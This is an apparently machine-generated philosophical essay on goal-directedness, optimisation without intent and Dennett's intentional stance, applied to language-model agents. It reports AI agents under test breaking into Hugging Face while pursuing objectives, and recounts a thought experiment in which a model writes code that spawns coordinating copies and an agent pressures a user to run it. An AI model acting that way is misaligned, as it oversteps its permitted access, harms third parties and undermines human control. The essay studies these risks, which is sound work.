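# Optimisation without intent, and what it means for an AI system to want something

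## The question and the ideas it needs

People call something goal-directed when it seems to work towards an end, as a person, a hunting animal, a guided missile or a firm does. Human beings who work towards an end usually also want and intend it, so everyday speech rarely needs to distinguish the three. The distinction matters for machines and groups, because a process can push the world towards an outcome that nothing in it intends. Now that AI systems act on their own for hours at a time, people disagree about what it means to say that such a system "wants" something.

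A homing torpedo detects a ship and turns whenever the ship turns. The crew who fired it want and intend to sink the ship. Few people would say the torpedo itself has a desire, though one could say that it wants to hit the ship in a thin sense, because it comes back to its target after every deflection.

In the second case, several shops let pricing programs set their prices, and the whole market settles at a high price. Each shop wants profit, but perhaps none wanted the common price level or even thought about it. That level is a collective outcome, a property of the group that no single member determines, and it is hard to say what, if anything, wanted it.

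The third case is a chatbot that writes "I want to help you." The chatbot is an obvious candidate for the one who wants, and it even writes that it does. But the developer trained it to write this way, and it would probably produce the sentence whether or not it had any such desire. The developer intended the replies to be helpful, but that does not settle whether the chatbot has any state that should be called a desire.

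### Belief, desire and intention

People ordinarily explain an action by a desire and a belief. In Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane gives the example of somebody who is hungry at midday and walks to a bakery for a sandwich. Hunger explains the walk only if the person also believes that the bakery sells sandwiches. A belief represents how things are, while a desire represents an outcome and disposes whoever has it to bring that outcome about. Both mental states are about something, a feature philosophers call "intentionality", which overlaps only partly in meaning with "intending".

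The belief and the desire can change separately, and either change can alter what you do. If you are hungry and learn that the bakery is shut, your belief changes and you walk to the supermarket instead, but your desire stays the same. If you have already eaten, you do not go, even though your belief about the bakery has not changed. The account therefore covers what a person would do in circumstances that have not arisen, which a list of past movements does not. It also shows why behaviour alone can mislead, since somebody else may walk to the same bakery to see the baker.

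In the full sense, *wanting* something means desiring it. In the behavioural sense, a system wants something if it returns to the same target whatever obstacle appears, which implies nothing about feelings or inner states. English has long allowed weaker uses of the word. Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* traces "want" from lacking, through needing (a motor "wants" a tune-up), to the modern sense of desire.

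To *intend* a result is to commit to a plan in order to bring it about. Wanting the result is not enough, since a person may want a cigarette and have firmly decided not to smoke. Foreseeing it is not enough either. If you buy the last sandwich, you may know that the next customer will go without, but depriving them is not part of your plan.

*Ill will* is wanting another's harm for its own sake. A burglar who smashes a window to steal the silver behind it intends the damage but may feel no ill will toward the owner. People, and presumably machines, can cause serious harm without ill will.

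### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow proposed an account of purpose that made no mention of belief or desire. The account grew out of wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). They looked only at what goes into an object and what comes out, ignoring what it is made of. They called active behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event.

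They thought only some machines were purposeful. Engineers design a roulette wheel to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it doesn't move towards a final condition. A user can use a gun to hit a target or fire it at random. But they called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful.

The difference is negative feedback, in which the gap between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does next. Suppose a torpedo's heading is off by an error *e*, and at each step it turns back by *k* times that error. The error after the step is then (1 − *k*)*e*. With *k* = 0.5, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. With *k* = 1.5, the torpedo overshoots to −5, comes back to 2.5, and still settles. With *k* = 2.5, the error runs 10, −15, 22.5, and the torpedo swings wider until it misses. Rosenblueth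 and colleagues described this last failure in words and compared it to a patient with cerebellar disease carrying a glass of water to the mouth. The hand swings more and more as the glass comes near, and the water spills.

In such a loop, the present error causes the present correction. The three authors could therefore keep the old word "teleology", meaning explanation by ends, while dropping the idea of a cause that comes after its effect. They also ranked purposeful behaviour by how far it looks ahead. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse will be.

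The philosopher Richard Taylor thought that the definition let in far too much. The 1943 paper had defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that a perfectly static object then "exhibits 'behavior'" as long as other things move around it. He also imagined a ship hauling in a torpedo by a cable attached to its nose. The torpedo reaches the ship, and the cable corrects every deviation on the way, so the definition would seem to count the torpedo as purposeful. It was also unclear how to identify the goal of a lifeless process without implicitly relying on a person's purpose, since one could call whatever state it ends in its "goal".

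The 1943 classification does exclude the cable example from purposeful behaviour. It treats purposeful behaviour as a kind of active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, and in the cable example the ship supplies it. But this answer has a serious drawback. The same paper gives the soaring flight of a bird as an example of *passive* behaviour, so the classification also excludes a bird soaring home to its nest, which surely has a goal.

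Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor emphatically objected to almost everything in their paper. Their best-known argument, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, is about a car that follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether it was driven by a human being or by mechanical sense organs and controls.

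Whether the driver is human makes very little difference to the man on the road, who should jump the same way in either case, and this counts in favour of the feedback view. It matters a great deal to a court, because only a human driver is an obvious candidate for intention and ill will. In his rejoinder, Taylor likewise focused on states of mind. He tied purpose to belief and desire, in a sense broad enough to include states that nobody is aware of. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold, even though he had not thought about it. So the two sides were partly defining different things. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that Taylor and other critics objected mainly to the black-box method and the word "teleological", and largely accepted the idea of feedback itself.

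Later accounts of goal-directedness met the same complaint, that they were too generous. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reports that the philosopher Ernest Nagel named two marks of a goal-directed system, plasticity and persistence. A plastic system can reach its goal by different paths and from different starting points. A persistent one compensates for disturbances, as the body does when it keeps the water content of the blood near 90%. But a marble in a bowl passes both tests, as Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Nagel therefore required that independent variables govern the system. Bedau answered with a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with temperature, and then with a steel pendulum above a magnet, which has two independent restoring forces but no goal. He concluded that a purely descriptive account, one that makes no reference to what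 is good, will not distinguish goal-directed systems from others.

In the behavioural sense, it may be better to treat wanting as a matter of degree, depending on how many kinds of obstacle a system can get round. A small ridge in the bowl stops the marble for ever, whereas a hungry person who finds the bakery shut goes somewhere else. The torpedo falls between them, since it can follow a ship through any number of turns but will run straight into a breakwater.

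*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that feedback explains how a system regulates its behaviour once a target is active, but not how the system got that target. An engineer gives a torpedo its target, but the origin of a language model's target takes longer to explain.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters to lower a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. After enough training, the model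 can plausibly continue almost any text, including text in which somebody wants something, such as a jilted lover's complaint or a shop assistant's offer of help.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, which Ann Dooms, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes as trial and error. The model receives a task and proposes actions, a formula scores the outcome, and training adjusts the parameters to make higher-scoring actions more likely. For a chatbot, the score commonly reflects which of several replies human raters preferred. This is roughly how a chatbot comes to say "I want to help you", since reinforcement learning makes the helpful way of talking it picked up in the first stage its usual manner.

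This is feedback too, and *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) notes that modern reinforcement learning is consistent with the cyberneticists' definition of goal-directedness as adaptive behaviour under the control of negative feedback. But this feedback corrects the parameters during training, which does not imply that the finished model tracks the score. The selected-for goal, which the training process rewarded, may therefore differ from the pursued goal, which the resulting system steers towards.

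Freshwater plankton illustrate the gap. They move up and down during the day in a way that keeps the light around them fairly constant, and experiments with lamps can show that they respond to light. But Okasha suggests that natural selection probably kept the habit because of an advantage that merely goes along with light, such as safety from predators. If an experimenter separated the two, the plankton would presumably still follow the light, even when doing so put them in danger.

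On its own, the model only produces text. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, compares it to a brain in a vat, with no hands or feet. A layer of ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns it into a system that can act, usually called an AI agent. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes its next command. This cycle repeats, perhaps thousands of times, until the model writes that the task is finished or the harness stops it.

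If a command fails, the error message becomes part of what the model reads, and the model can take it into account in the next command. The loop has the shape that Rosenblueth and colleagues described, except in how the error is determined. The torpedo's makers defined the error it corrects as an angle or a distance. An agent has to judge from the text how far it is from finishing, and its judgement may differ from what the person who set the task had in mind.

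### Why the word matters now

The argument about such systems became heated after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the journalist Casey Newton quotes a critic who thinks it is a category error to talk of intent in such a case: "The only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action." Newton replies that nobody programmed the models to attack another company. He says they did it because their makers train them to achieve objectives, and they go to ever greater lengths to do so.

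Dooms sees the episode as the work of agents without malicious intentions, in a system that scored their actions badly and failed to detect some of them. She also worries that talk of models having "gone rogue" draws attention away from the company's own technical blunders. Cochrane, in the Information Age article, goes further and denies that agents have goals of their own. A thermostat regulates the temperature without having that goal, and on this view an agent's sub-goals, however surprising, are meaningless apart from the aims that people gave it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, by contrast, thinks it practically certain that AI systems have wants, but the definition he relies on, which Cheung quotes, requires only "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims".

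These views conflict less than they seem to. Dooms denies ill will, the critic in Newton's column denies intention, and Gowers asserts wanting in the behavioural sense, so all three could be right. Even Cochrane's denial is about where the ultimate goals come from. Rao makes a useful distinction in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, an essay written with AI assistance: the agents plainly planned for themselves, but nobody has shown that they invented a final goal of their own.

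The harder disagreement is over whether "the agents wanted it" explains anything that "training rewarded it" does not. If the phrase only redescribes what the agents did, the critics are right that it adds nothing, and it may well do harm by shifting blame away from the people who built and ran the system. The phrase is useful if it helps predict what an agent will do when its usual route is blocked in a situation that was not in its training. The intentional stance, which is philosophers' term for predicting a system by treating it as rational, depends on such predictions being possible.

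## Optimisation that no agent carries out

An engineer gave the torpedo its target and built the mechanism that steers it. Other processes also end up in a narrow range of outcomes, although nobody chose the outcome and no part of them steers. The feature they share with the torpedo is usually called *optimisation*, and several people who work on AI have tried to define it without mentioning what anyone wants.

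### A small target and a wide basin

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a much smaller set of configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. The smaller set is the target, and the wide range is the *basin of attraction*, a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time. Flint's definition covers the whole system, both the thing that changes and whatever changes it, so it can be applied without identifying an "optimiser" inside.

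One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It holds a guess *x* and repeatedly lowers the quantity (*x*² − 2)² by replacing *x* with *x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2). A guess of 1 becomes 1.004 after one step and eventually reaches 1.41421. If you overwrite the guess with 3 while the program is running, it returns to the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or print nonsense. Flint's basin includes every number the computer can store, which is too broad. A guess of −1 settles at −1.41421, the other number whose square is two, and a guess of exactly 0 never moves, because the slope there is zero. Above about 22.4, each correction overshoots by more than the last and the guess moves further and further from the answer, as the torpedo did when it turned too hard.

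A ball in a bowl, which passed Nagel's two tests, fits this definition too. The target is the bottom, and the basin is everywhere inside the rim. Flint imagines adding a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom, and which can lift it over a barrier that would otherwise stop it. The system can now overcome much more to reach the same target, so Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. The robot also brings new weaknesses. Cutting one wire may disable it, and changing one sign in its code may make it carry the ball to the top instead. No similarly small change would make gravity take the ball somewhere else. Flint calls the robot's capacity to be redirected in this way retargetability, and suggests that it points towards what people mean by an agent.

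A growing tree is an optimising system too. Its target is the set of all arrangements in which the tree has reached full size, which are numerous but make up a minute fraction of the ways the same atoms could be arranged. If you saw off a branch, the tree ends up with a different shape but still grows to full size, and many species (though not most pines) will sprout again from the stump if cut down. Yet no separate part of the tree optimises the rest. Natural selection explains why such trees exist, but it doesn't make this particular tree grow. The DNA isn't a separate optimiser either, because it is in every cell and can do nothing without the rest of the cell.

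Flint's house example has a team of builders sealed in a chamber with materials, food and a blueprint. If somebody removes a wall during the night, the builders put it back in the morning. They intend to build a house, but the definition applies to them exactly as it applies to the tree, so optimisation in this sense neither requires intention nor rules it out. The definition excludes rolling billiard balls, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. It also excludes a bottle cap, which keeps water in but does nothing to bring spilt water back.

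### How small is small?

Gas spreading through a box is a harder case. If 100 molecules start in the left half, they soon spread until roughly half are on each side. If you push them into a corner, they spread out again, so the gas seems to have a target, a basin and robustness. Flint discusses the universe as a whole, which also tends towards disorder, and answers that the target there is not small. The same answer works for the box. Each molecule can be on the left or the right, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, and the gas has moved into a region that contains about 96% of them, those with between 40 and 60 molecules on the left.

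But this depends on what you count. If you record only the number of molecules on the left, there are 101 possible values, of which 21 lie between 40 and 60. The target is now about a fifth of the possibilities, and the gas looks like a modest optimiser, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

Using the finest possible count does not help, because it excludes too much. A mushroom growing in a sealed box of compost gives off heat and gases, and by the second law of thermodynamics, the atoms can be arranged in more ways that produce the box's final condition than its initial one. By that count, neither the box nor the chamber with the builders has moved towards a smaller set. Flint proposes either assuming an outside source of power or judging a system only up to some time *T*. These repairs deal with the fact that everything eventually runs down, but they don't settle how to count.

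It is also easy to enlarge a basin with hardly any improvement in optimisation. A program that only sets a number to zero takes 256 possible starting values to a single result if the number has 8 binary digits, and about 18 billion billion if it has 64.

In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail acknowledges that optimisation has no accepted formal definition. It is willing to count even simple systems like the ball as optimisers, though it finds agents more interesting. That seems reasonable to me only if we add that whether a set of possible states counts as small depends on how we choose to describe the system. Once we have fixed the description, whether the system moves into a small set of states is a matter of fact.

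### Optimisation in bits

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a way to measure how strongly a process optimises. The method ranks all possible outcomes from best to worst, counts those at least as good as the one the process reached, and divides that count by the total. The result is the chance that an outcome picked at random would be at least as good. The optimisation power in bits is log₂ of the reciprocal of that chance.

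Suppose that 1,024 outcomes are equally likely and a process lands among the best 8. It has exerted log₂(1024/8) = log₂ 128 = 7 bits of optimisation. Landing among the best 512 would take only 1 bit, and hitting the single best outcome would take 10, because each further bit halves the size of the target.

Yudkowsky also uses the ranking to answer the puzzle about entropy. If a switch decides whether the world is saved, and you force it into the right position without knowing how it was set, the second law of thermodynamics requires you to shed one bit of disorder somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. Nobody cares about the photon, so by your ranking the world has become more orderly. If you cared equally about every particle in the universe, you could never improve anything.

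But the ranking brings back the problem of the convenient target. Flip a coin 30 times, and whatever sequence comes up, one can say that some process was aiming at exactly that sequence and scored 30 bits. Yudkowsky's remedy is to count the length of the goal's description against the score. Specifying an arbitrary sequence of 30 flips takes 30 bits, which cancels the score. Talk of a goal is useful only when a short description of the goal predicts a lot about what happens. Even then there may be a simpler account. If a coin always lands heads, we can describe that pattern without attributing a goal to the coin.

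The measure also reveals little about skill. If you examine 128 of the 1,024 outcomes at random and keep the best, it will rank about eighth on average, which scores 7 bits. A clever process might get the same score on its first attempt. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post complained that the formula leaves out the number of trials. This is a serious omission for anyone who wants to compare processes.

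### Selection and control

A process can hit a small target by examining many candidates and keeping the best. It can also do so by repeatedly correcting one system, as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a single room through the day. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) argued that the word "optimisation" conflates the two. In *selection*, a process produces a candidate, gets a score for it and tries again. Poor candidates waste only time and effort, and the process is judged by its final choice. In *control*, there is one trajectory. Each move affects what is possible afterwards, and the full result is known only when it is too late to change.

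Natural selection belongs under selection because organisms vary and the variants that reproduce more become common. Demski also puts gradient descent there, the method that found the square root of two above and that developers use to adjust a language model's parameters. A developer can let gradient descent produce useless models for thousands of steps and keep only the last one, although it may look more like control because it nudges one set of numbers along one path. The thermostat clearly belongs under control, because if it lets the room get cold one night, nobody can discard that night and try again.

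Counting bits of optimisation is much easier for selection, where the candidates can be counted directly, than for a controller, where one has to say what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines this baseline as a probability distribution over outcomes if nobody acts, or if one takes some default action. Suppose an unheated room would be equally likely to be at any of 32 temperatures, and a thermostat holds it at 20 degrees. This counts as 5 bits of optimisation. In a mild May, the room might be at 20 degrees half the time anyway, so the same result would count as 1 bit.

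Demski is unsure how sharp the line between searchers and controllers is, and some processes fall on both sides of it. *I used to define "agent" as "both a searcher and a controller"* gives the example of a virus that keeps mutating while doctors try to wipe it out. In the short term, evolution there behaves like a controller that keeps the virus in existence. A chess program is a controller because it has to play one game in which every move matters, but it picks each move by searching a great many positions in an internal model of the game. The real game then shows how good the choice was. Demski thinks the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

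A selection process can also produce agents that control their surroundings. Evolution produced animals this way, and training produces AI agents. As with the plankton, the goal such an agent pursues can differ from the goal it was selected for.

### What selection rewards and what its products pursue

Human appetite is the familiar example. A liking for sweet food presumably spread because, when food was scarce, people who sought out sugar were more likely to survive and have children. Evolution has no intentions, so surviving offspring were its goal only in the sense that it selected for traits that produced them. But people pursue sweetness itself. They enjoy artificially sweetened drinks, which contain almost no energy, and they keep eating sugar when it damages their health.

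Learning about the gap between what evolution selected for and what people want does not close it. A biologist who knows why sexual desire evolved may still use contraception. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), an essay about AI risk, makes a similar point about mammals, which evolved to care about raising their young but not about spreading their genes through the universe. Evolution could not have given them the aim of spreading their genes directly, since they had no idea what a gene was.

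For most of human history, eating sweet food usually meant eating nourishing food, which is why selection could favour the appetite for sweetness. But if sweetness and nourishment went together so reliably, what makes it true that selection favoured one rather than the other?

### Fodor's argument about traits that occur together

In *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings* (London Review of Books, 2007), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the theory of natural selection cannot answer such questions. One of his examples, taken from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, is the church of San Marco in Venice. The arches that hold up its dome leave roughly triangular spaces between them, called spandrels. You cannot have the arches without the spandrels, but because an architect had the dome in mind, it is clear that the arches are there to support it and the spandrels are a by-product.

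Breeders also have a goal in mind. In a forty-year experiment, scientists bred silver foxes for tameness, and the tame foxes also tended to have floppy ears and short curly tails. The breeders can say which trait they were selecting for, but no one directs natural selection, so there is no one to ask about polar bears. They live among snow and ice, so being white and matching their surroundings have always gone together, and the same bears would have survived whichever of the two mattered. Fodor concluded that the theory of natural selection leaves open which of them, if either, the bears were selected for.

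Several philosophers and biologists replied on the letters page. Simon Blackburn pointed out that two traits can occur together while only one of them helps. Animals with eyes also carry the weight of the proteins in their eyeballs, but their advantage comes from seeing. Jerry Coyne and Philip Kitcher imagined that all the paler bears happened to be born on a Thursday, which would not mean that selection favoured being born on a Thursday. The standard definition, which the philosopher Elliott Sober gave in 1984 and repeats in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), is that there is selection *for* a trait if having it causes organisms to reproduce more. Hearts, for example, pump blood and make a thumping noise. If an experimenter could muffle the noise, the animal would presumably do just as well, but it would die if its heart thumped without pumping.

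Changing the surroundings can separate traits in the same way. In an orange landscape, a white bear would no longer match its background. Fodor accepted this and agreed that experimenters could tell the two traits apart. But he objected that experimenters have minds and can consider what would happen in an orange landscape, while selection acted only on bears that lived in a white one.

Godfrey-Smith, in *It Got Eaten*, has what seems to me the best answer.

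Suppose that an animal's outer colour and the colour of an internal organ always vary together, and a predator spots a badly camouflaged animal and eats it. Only the outer colour contributed to that death. The same can be true of a thousand deaths, and selection against the outer colour consists of such deaths. A claim about what would have happened if the colours had been different only summarises what they actually did, so selection does not require anything to detect those alternatives.

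Sober makes a different objection to the argument. Fodor, by then writing with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, held that facts about what would have happened require either a mind or general laws of selection, and that there are no such laws. Sober offers R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio as a counterexample. If males outnumber females in a population, mating is random, and sons and daughters take the same resources to rear, there will be selection for producing daughters. This holds for any population that meets the conditions, including ones that have never existed, and no mind is involved.

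These replies deal with hearts and hidden organs, but whiteness and camouflage are harder to separate. Tim Lewens, another of the letter writers, conceded that dyeing the bears green would not separate them, because the bears are camouflaged by being white. Both traits are involved in the same deaths. A bear moved to an orange landscape would keep its white fur, which would show what selection produced but not which description of the advantage is right. Coyne and Kitcher think nobody needs to choose between the two descriptions.

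For goals, however, the difference can matter a great deal. Fodor mentions a peahen who has only seen big tails that were also colourful. Her history may not settle which feature she is after, but an experimenter can show her a big, dull tail and see what she does. An animal can therefore pursue a definite goal even when it is ambiguous which goal was selected for. Training can leave the same ambiguity in an AI system, and according to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this can lead to failure even if the developer has specified the reward perfectly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general proof that a system trained in an environment that fits several goals may pursue the wrong one elsewhere.

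### Is the danger in the search or in the agent?

If strong optimisation needs no agent, it might also be dangerous without one. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues for this with a story about a language model that is very good at answering questions but has no wants, no memory and no plans longer than about ten seconds of human thought. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

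In the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. The essay also describes what might have happened if the user had run it. In that version, copies of the model find that their efforts are badly coordinated and write programs to fix this. Those programs call more copies, until a population of programs is pursuing paperclips very efficiently. The original model never wanted any of this and only gave a good answer to a question for which a very good answer happened to be an agent.

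"Optimality" here means the quality of the answers. The essay claims that strong enough answers bring dangerous things within reach, whether or not the system giving them has motives. Forbidding the model to call itself does not help, because it can recommend calling another model. Even if the user asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the best advice may be a technology that somebody could use to kill everyone.

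This is a thought experiment, and its later steps depend on the model being extraordinarily capable. But the first step has become realistic, because the program in the story is a crude version of the harness that developers now routinely put around language models. A developer therefore can't establish that a model is safe to use just by showing that it has no desires.

The obvious objection is that optimisation and agency are not independent. In practice, plans rarely go as expected. Suppliers run out of stock and programs crash, so hitting a small target usually requires noticing what has gone wrong and correcting it, often in surroundings that nobody described in advance. A system that can do this reliably represents its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal, which is roughly what people mean by an agent. On this view, a system's power to bring about outcomes in the world cannot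 keep increasing unless its agency increases too.

The essay partly concedes this. It calls the first program an agent, since it has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it, and it expects any such model to do its damage through agents. It also says that declining to run the code would be much harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the user to run it. This matters in practice because people can refuse a dangerous answer that a system merely offers, but may not have that chance if an agent resists their refusal.

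## Predicting a system by treating it as rational

A person playing chess against a computer can know nothing about its circuits or code and still predict that it won't give away its queen for a pawn. They do this by treating the program as a player that knows the rules and wants to win. People predict one another in much the same way. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) called this method the intentional stance and argued that anything whose behaviour it predicts reliably, and in quantity, really does have beliefs and desires. If he is right, whether an AI system wants something depends largely on how well one can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does.

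### Three stances towards one chess program

To take the *physical stance* towards a chess computer, you find out the state of every part and use the laws of physics to calculate what happens next. In principle this works for anything, but nobody could do it for a whole computer. In the *design stance*, you ignore the materials and assume that the machine works as its makers designed it. If you had the code, you could trace which move the program will make without knowing whether it runs on silicon or brass gears. Such predictions fail when the machine breaks. Dennett's example is an alarm clock full of liquid helium, where you have to go back to physics to predict what it will do. In the *intentional stance*, you ignore the code as well, look for a good move and predict that the computer will play it.

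In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) applies all three stances to a chess computer in John Conway's Game of Life. Life is a grid of cells, each on or off and each with eight neighbours. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on (or stays on), and all other cells go off. A row of three cells that are on therefore turns into a column of three. The two end cells have only one neighbour on and go off, while the cells above and below the middle one have three and come on. At the next tick the column turns back into a row. That rule is the entire physics of the grid, so predictions from the physical stance are perfect.

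Some groups of cells behave like objects. A glider, which has five cells, reappears one step further along a diagonal every four ticks, and another arrangement, the eater, can destroy it. When you predict in terms of gliders and eaters, you have moved to the design stance, and your predictions are no longer certain, because stray live cells can disrupt these patterns. With enough of these parts, one could build a general-purpose computer of about ten trillion cells. At a millimetre per cell, the screen would be three kilometres wide.

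Now suppose this computer is playing chess. To predict white's next move, you could calculate trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, or you could look at the position and work out the best move. The second method takes perhaps a minute, but it may give the wrong answer because the program may play badly. When the stances disagree, Dennett trusts the physical prediction most and the intentional stance least. But the more trustworthy predictions usually take more calculation than anyone can do.

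### Ascribing beliefs and desires

To use the intentional strategy, you first treat the system as rational. You then work out which beliefs it *ought* to have, and then which desires, given its place in the world and its purpose. You predict that it will do whatever furthers those desires if those beliefs are true. A chess program ought to know where the pieces stand and what the rules allow, and it ought to want checkmate. If it would lose a rook a few moves after taking your knight, you predict that it will leave the knight alone.

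Dennett gives some rules of thumb for working out which beliefs and desires a system ought to have. You assume it believes all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A person in a crowded room normally knows where the door is, but not the ratio of people with spectacles to people with trousers, although anyone could count them. A false belief needs a special explanation, and most of that explanation consists of true beliefs. For example, a man believes something false because Jones told him so and he knows that Jones is clever and had no reason to lie. For people, the basic desires include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and you assume they also desire whatever they believe to be a means to these. You start by assuming perfect rationality and lower your expectations as the case requires.

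Attributing beliefs and desires in this way is circular. You need to know the system's desires to judge which truths are relevant to it, and you need to know its beliefs to work out what means it will want to use. This causes few problems as long as the first guess about desires comes from somewhere else, such as shared biology and long acquaintance for people, or the rules of chess for a chess program.

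The predictions are usually coarse. Dennett reckons that in chess the intentional stance can typically rule out about ninety per cent of the legal moves. If there are 40 legal moves and 4 remain, the chance of guessing the right one rises from 1 in 40 to 1 in 4. Likewise, one can often be confident about which side a politician will take without being able to predict their exact words.

### Why the pattern is more than a useful fiction

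Treating a system as rational may seem to be just a convenience for people who can't do the physics. Dennett discusses a version of this worry that he owes to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians can calculate the movement of every particle on Earth. They predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, without ever thinking of him as wanting anything. If belief is only a convenience for limited minds, then from the Martians' point of view human beings have no beliefs.

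Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. The broker could have placed the same order with countless different finger movements, or somebody else could have placed it, and the effect on the market would have been the same. A list of particle movements, however exact, doesn't group these cases together. An ordinary listener can also make predictions that would astonish the Martians. She overhears a woman on the telephone say that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and should pick up some wine, and she predicts that a car will stop outside with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians could make the same prediction only by calculating every junction and near-collision on the way. You can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact.

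*Real Patterns* makes the idea more exact with a test from data compression. Suppose a picture has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so that the rows line up into five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and then listing the dots that break it usually takes fewer. Each position in the list takes 10 bits (2¹⁰ is 1,024, which is enough for 900 positions), so listing nine wrong dots takes 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the list takes 2,250 bits, which is more than sending every dot, but a more efficient code would need only about 730. If every dot is as likely to be wrong as right, no code saves anything on average, and the picture no longer contains the bars.

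On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every dot, even if nobody has thought of that description. "It plays good chess" is a very short description of what ten trillion cells are doing. Astrology also offers an elaborate system of patterns, but Dennett observes that nobody has got rich by betting on them, only by selling them.

Two patterns can be real in the same data. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who have different accounts of what a woman named Ella believes and wants. Each account predicts most of what she does, and each observer treats the failures as noise. They sometimes disagree about something momentous, and neither is right every time. If neither does better in the long run, Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which account gives her real beliefs. He therefore calls his position a *mild*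 realism. Jerry Fodor, whose argument about polar bears appeared above, wanted a stronger realism, which also requires beliefs to be structures in the brain, rather like sentences. Dennett thought some version of that might well be true, but he treated it as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, applies the idea of compression to slime moulds, single-celled organisms that can find the shortest way through a maze to food. A control theorist can model the mould as a network of feedback loops, and a developmental biologist can model it as many small regions that each pursue local goals. A cognitive scientist would probably deny that it is an agent, because it has no working memory and doesn't represent a goal. Hallgren thinks that each model captures something that the others leave out. That seems right as long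 as the models are tested by experiment. If two of them predict different behaviour in a maze the mould has met before, researchers can put it back in the maze and check the predictions against what it does.

### The lectern and the thermostat

If successful prediction is enough for belief, then everything seems to have beliefs. Dennett raised this triviality objection himself, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. Suppose the lectern is rational, believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict, correctly, that it will stay where it is.

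Dennett answers that ascribing beliefs and desires to the lectern gives us no new predictive power. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The compression test leads to the same conclusion, since "it stays where it is" is shorter than any explanation that mentions the centre of civilisation. With the chess program, by contrast, we ascribe the desire to win first and use it to predict something about the next move.

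The thermostat is harder to dismiss, since it responds to its surroundings. Dennett will grant it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But he adds that it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. If you connect it to a different sensor and switch, it will control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train. So it can be said to believe only that something is too high or too low.

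Connecting the device to the world in more ways makes it harder to move to a different job. Dennett imagines giving it an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs it could do without being rebuilt, until there is practically only one thing its states could be about. Dennett says there is no particular moment at which real belief begins. The behaviour that the stance predicts is not quite all that matters to him, because a system that behaves in such varied ways must have a great deal going on inside.

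A chess program is more like the thermostat than its skill suggests. It receives and returns symbols, so it could equally well play a war game with the same rules under different names. The AI agents that developers now run on ordinary computers are much harder to reassign in this way, because they read error messages, search the web and change their plans based on what they find.

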